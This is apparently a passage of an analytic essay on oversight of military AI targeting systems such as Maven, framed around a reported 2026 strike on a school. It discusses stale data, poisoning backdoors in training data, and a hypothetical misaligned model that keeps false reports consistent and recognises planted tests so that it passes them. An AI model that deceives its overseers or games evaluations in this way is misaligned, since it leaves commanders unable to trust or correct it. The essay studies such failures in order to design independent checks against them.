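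Senior officers may also have received later messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN's account, which Reed (2026) relays in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. The targets went onto the strike list anyway.

The accounts differ on AI's role. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI, old imagery, and staff cuts contributed to the strike. EconoTimes adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site, and that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

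All of these accounts could be true, because a program can recommend a site based on an old record and a person can then approve it. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders can't tell how much Maven contributed. The accounts may not be independent, since a few officials could have spoken to several newsrooms.

None of these accounts describes an Iranian deception. According to Semafor, public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target.

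After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's official databases. These changes should help with old records, but the new check is part of Maven itself, so a fault in how Maven interprets buildings could cause it both to mislabel a building and to wrongly indicate that the intelligence is consistent.

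### How a faulty system controls an honest stream

Britain controlled the German agent channel in 1944 by deciding what every agent sent. A stream can also lose its independence at the receiving end. Suppose a refugee, a camera and an interception post all supply accurate reports, but the reports reach the commander only through one faulty program. That program determines what the commander sees, so each stream is in effect a controlled channel, although no enemy has touched the source.

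The number of streams a fault affects depends on where it is. If it is in the model that labels photographs, the intercepts and the refugee's report can still contradict that model. A fault in a component that every stream uses affects them all. Vincent describes such a component in Maven. It is a layer that Palantir calls the Ontology, and it connects data to the real places and equipment they concern.

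This layer might wrongly record a building as a barracks. A photograph then shows a crowd arriving in the morning, someone mentions a timetable in an intercepted call, and an agent reports food deliveries. Each would fit a school equally well, but once the system attaches them to a barracks, they look like three kinds of evidence that soldiers live there.

The possibility of a faulty fusion system affects how a commander should count sources. Suppose ten streams run through the system and two run outside it. If the system is faulty, all ten of its reports may be wrong, and a majority vote among the twelve would then pick the wrong answer. If the commander instead counts everything from the system as one report, the two outside streams can outvote it, provided they don't share an error of their own.

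### Old records and learned bias

Old records can mislead even a system that works as designed. Suppose 1% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. After seven years, about 7% of the records will be wrong. According to The Decoder, some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. At the same rate, 10 to 18% of such records would be wrong.

Only the date of an old photograph shows that it is out of date. Several reviews of the same photograph may also look like repeated confirmation, although they add no new observation of the site.

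A learned bias is an error a model picks up from its training examples. If analysts have labelled nearly every walled compound near a base as military, a model trained on their labels will probably do the same. The analysts may then mistake its agreement for confirmation, even though the model learned the pattern from them.

An average can hide such a bias. A model that is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time under cloud will average 90.5% if a tenth of its images are cloudy. An enemy who knows about the weakness can wait for cloud. Likewise, a model that has learned to rely on one kind of input, as many did in the experiments, may do well until that input is false.

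### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also try to plant the fault there. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes on text that included some malicious documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden response that the model gives only when its input contains the trigger.

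About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which was more than 20 times as long as the smallest model's. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

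Making a model produce gibberish is a modest achievement, and a user would notice it at once. The study left open whether so few documents could train a much larger model to do something subtler, such as overlook a particular kind of vehicle. A backdoor of that sort would suit a deceiver well, because the model would work normally until the enemy used the trigger.

After Minab, the military added more public information to the targeting process, which could help a system detect that a supposed barracks has a school's website. But an enemy can also create a website, so this new channel is only partly outside the enemy's control.

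### A model with aims of its own

A fusion system might also mislead its users because a model inside it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions until 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over contract terms that Anthropic took to court.

No account of Minab suggests that a model in Maven had hidden aims, but outsiders would find it hard to rule this out. METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reporting on the risks of its models. Such a review can examine a company's tests and reasoning, but it usually depends partly on what the company chooses to share.

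A model's abilities are generally easier to judge than its aims. A model that keeps failing at a task, even with help, probably can't do it, but good behaviour in a test doesn't prove good aims. Reassurance based on limited ability weakens as models become more capable, and a military will usually want the more capable model.

### Where the comparison with an enemy deceiver breaks down

Deceivers put false evidence where it will help them most, as Fortitude's staff did when they placed their imaginary army opposite Calais. An ordinary fault is untargeted, so a program that mistakes supply columns for armoured divisions will do so wherever there are supply columns, including places where the mistake makes no difference. The error may therefore show up in many unimportant cases before it causes a disaster, if someone checks them.

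A faulty classifier also doesn't react to being investigated, as a deceiver can, so it keeps making the same mistake while engineers study it. When the Germans doubted a report in 1944, the British could read about the doubt and have an agent explain it away.

Accidental errors may support the commander's beliefs more often than they contradict them. A model trained on past analysts' judgments will share some of their assumptions, so some of its errors will look plausible to later analysts.

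The defender can inspect and test its own fusion system, which is a large advantage over the Germans, who could not do the same with the Twenty Committee. Engineers can run the same reports through an earlier version of the system, remove one stream to see what changes, or test the system on thousands of invented cases.

A misaligned model could take away much of this advantage. It might have access to every intelligence stream, the commander's questions and the engineers' checks, which is more than the British had even when they were reading German messages. It could then keep its false reports consistent and behave well whenever it was being examined. How much of this it could do depends on its access. A model that only summarises cables cannot alter a satellite image in another system, so limiting access protects a service even if nobody can establish the model's aims.

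### A stream interpreted outside the system

The most direct check is to have people or a different program interpret at least one stream without the fusion system and report the result to the commander by a separate route. At Minab, an interpreter could have examined a recent satellite image, without seeing the target label, and reported what the building appeared to be. The new wall and separate entrance might then have led someone to question the label.

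The outside interpreters must not rely on the same database, or they will repeat its errors. Even a different AI model may share some of the first model's mistakes, as the comparisons of language models showed. According to CSIS, a Pentagon official has promised that the department will never again be "single-threaded" on one vendor's model. Using several vendors would help if one model failed, but all the models could still read the same out-of-date record.

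They also need a way to be heard. The analyst who recorded the change at Minab in 2019 did so outside the main database, but the warning went no further. The same happened to the doubts about Curveball.

A small outside team could do a great deal by checking a random sample of targets. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 342 a day. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% were wrong, and that a team checked 20 chosen at random each day and recognised 80% of the wrong ones. It would find one about every three days, or about 12 of the 260 wrong targets over the 38 days. That would save few of the people at risk, but the team would have a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong target in the first week, early enough to look for a fault that might be causing other errors.

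The team would also make mistakes. If it wrongly disputed 5% of the sound targets, it would raise about one false objection a day, so only about a quarter of its objections would be right. Someone would have to settle each objection by checking the original evidence.

### Raw reports and source records

A service can do that only if it keeps the original photographs, recordings and messages in a store that the fusion system can read but not change. A summary may leave out the detail that the system misunderstood. If the service discovers a fault, it can also use the store to reinterpret old reports and find other judgments that the fault affected.

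The system should label its own conclusions to distinguish them from observations. Otherwise it may record a building as a barracks in a database on Monday, read the entry on Tuesday and count it as further evidence, which would be circular reporting within a single system.

American intelligence agencies already have rules for recording sources. *Intelligence Community Directive 206*, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, requires finished analysis to cite the reports behind it and to describe what affects the quality of the important ones. It also tells analysts how to summarise the overall strengths and weaknesses of their sources. A reader can then see that three statements come from one informant, or that a photograph is seven years old.

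The directive was written for assessments that people read, and a yellow box on a map has little room for footnotes. The box could link to the same information, including the date of the newest image, the original reports, the model version and any unresolved warnings. A program can also cite a genuine report for a claim it does not support, so somebody has to read a sample of the cited reports.

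People can ignore even a complete record. If CNN's sources are right, the databases contained warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and commanders bypassed those warnings to produce targets quickly. A stronger rule would require the system to block any target with an unresolved warning unless a named officer gave a written reason for proceeding.

### Planted cases with known answers

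A service can also measure its system's errors by inserting cases whose answers it knows. A test team might assemble photographs, intercepts and agent reports about an invented site, send them through the normal route and compare the system's conclusion with the right answer.

If the system errs in a proportion *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets *n* planted cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that figure must be no more than 5%:

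*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The table gives the smallest number of cases that is enough, with the errors to expect among 13,000 real targets.

| Error rate | Planted cases needed | Errors among 13,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 260 |
| 1% | 299 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 1 |

Planted cases can therefore reveal common errors in a small number of tests, but finding rare errors takes many more. If a system made no errors on 149 planted cases, that would be some evidence that its error rate is below 2%, but a system that made 13 fatal mistakes in 13,000 cases would usually pass the same test.

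Choosing test cases carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose one target in 200 is a building that has changed its use, and the system gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.25%, so a random test would need 1,197 cases. If the testers used only buildings that had changed their use, five would be enough. But they would first have to think of that kind of error, and they would miss a backdoor unless they happened to include its trigger.

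The arithmetic also fails if the system can recognise the planted cases. Invented reports may be tidier than real ones, carry dates that don't match, or reuse material from the model's training data. If the system has an ordinary fault, the only problem is that the test measures performance on unusually easy cases. But a misaligned model might behave correctly whenever it recognised a test and mislead its users the rest of the time.

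Suppose a fusion system would err in 2% of real cases, but recognises 90% of planted cases as tests and gets those right. Its error rate in the test falls to 0.2%, so testers need 1,497 planted cases instead of 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If it recognises every planted case, it will make no errors in the test, however many cases they use.

A tester who is unsure whether this is happening should draw a weaker conclusion from a clean result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a 2% error rate and a 90% chance that it makes no errors. After 149 correct answers on cases that the system can't recognise, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.5%. If a faulty system has a 50% chance of recognising every test, the same result lowers the chance of a fault only to about 5.5%, and further tests can't bring it below about 5.3%.

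Testers can make the test harder to recognize by inserting false material at the sensor or reporting post, where it goes through the same steps as real data. They must also make sure that nobody bombs the invented site, so someone, or some part of the software, must have a list of the false cases. If the fusion system can read that list, the test is worthless. People outside the office that runs Maven should keep the list, because that office has an interest in a good result.

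Real cases whose answers emerge later avoid this problem. After an important strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency typically reviews all relevant images and reports as the third stage of a damage assessment. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab, according to three sources. Another official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. If such reviews cover only the strikes that became public, however, they will be of little use for estimating how often the system is wrong.

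### Delay, staffing and missed connections

Each of these checks takes time or people, and the case for a single system is strong. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven in army exercises matched one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Pooled data can also reveal weak signs that separate teams would each dismiss.

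Speed can also save lives. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports a general's testimony that AI tools cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The general gave no count of the aircraft saved, but a pilot flying towards a missile battery can't wait for a second team to interpret the radar.

Minab may be the strongest argument for connecting systems. If the Los Angeles Times account is right, a separate tool already held the necessary information, and linking that tool to the target database could have brought it to someone's attention. Keeping the systems separate preserved the correct observation but also kept it from the people who needed it. A service should therefore keep the interpretations separate until each is recorded, then bring them together before anyone acts.

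How long a check may take depends on the decision. A warning to an aircrew has to go out at once, and a check for faults in the system that sent it can come later. A strike on a building that has been on a target list for years can usually wait another hour. American doctrine already includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone took this step before the Minab strike.

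Checking every target this way would take fewer people than the 2,000 in the old targeting cell. If an outside interpreter needed half an hour per target, 342 targets a day would take 171 hours, or about 22 people working eight-hour shifts. At four hours per target, it would take 171 people. The first day of the war, with more than 1,000 targets, would have required several times as many, but analysts could have checked known buildings before the war began.

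Finding suitable people may be harder than paying for them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one.

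Outside reviewers also need protection when their conclusions are unwelcome. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. According to Cohen's sources, the assessment angered the White House and the defense secretary, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said senior leaders did not want to repeat that episode after Minab.
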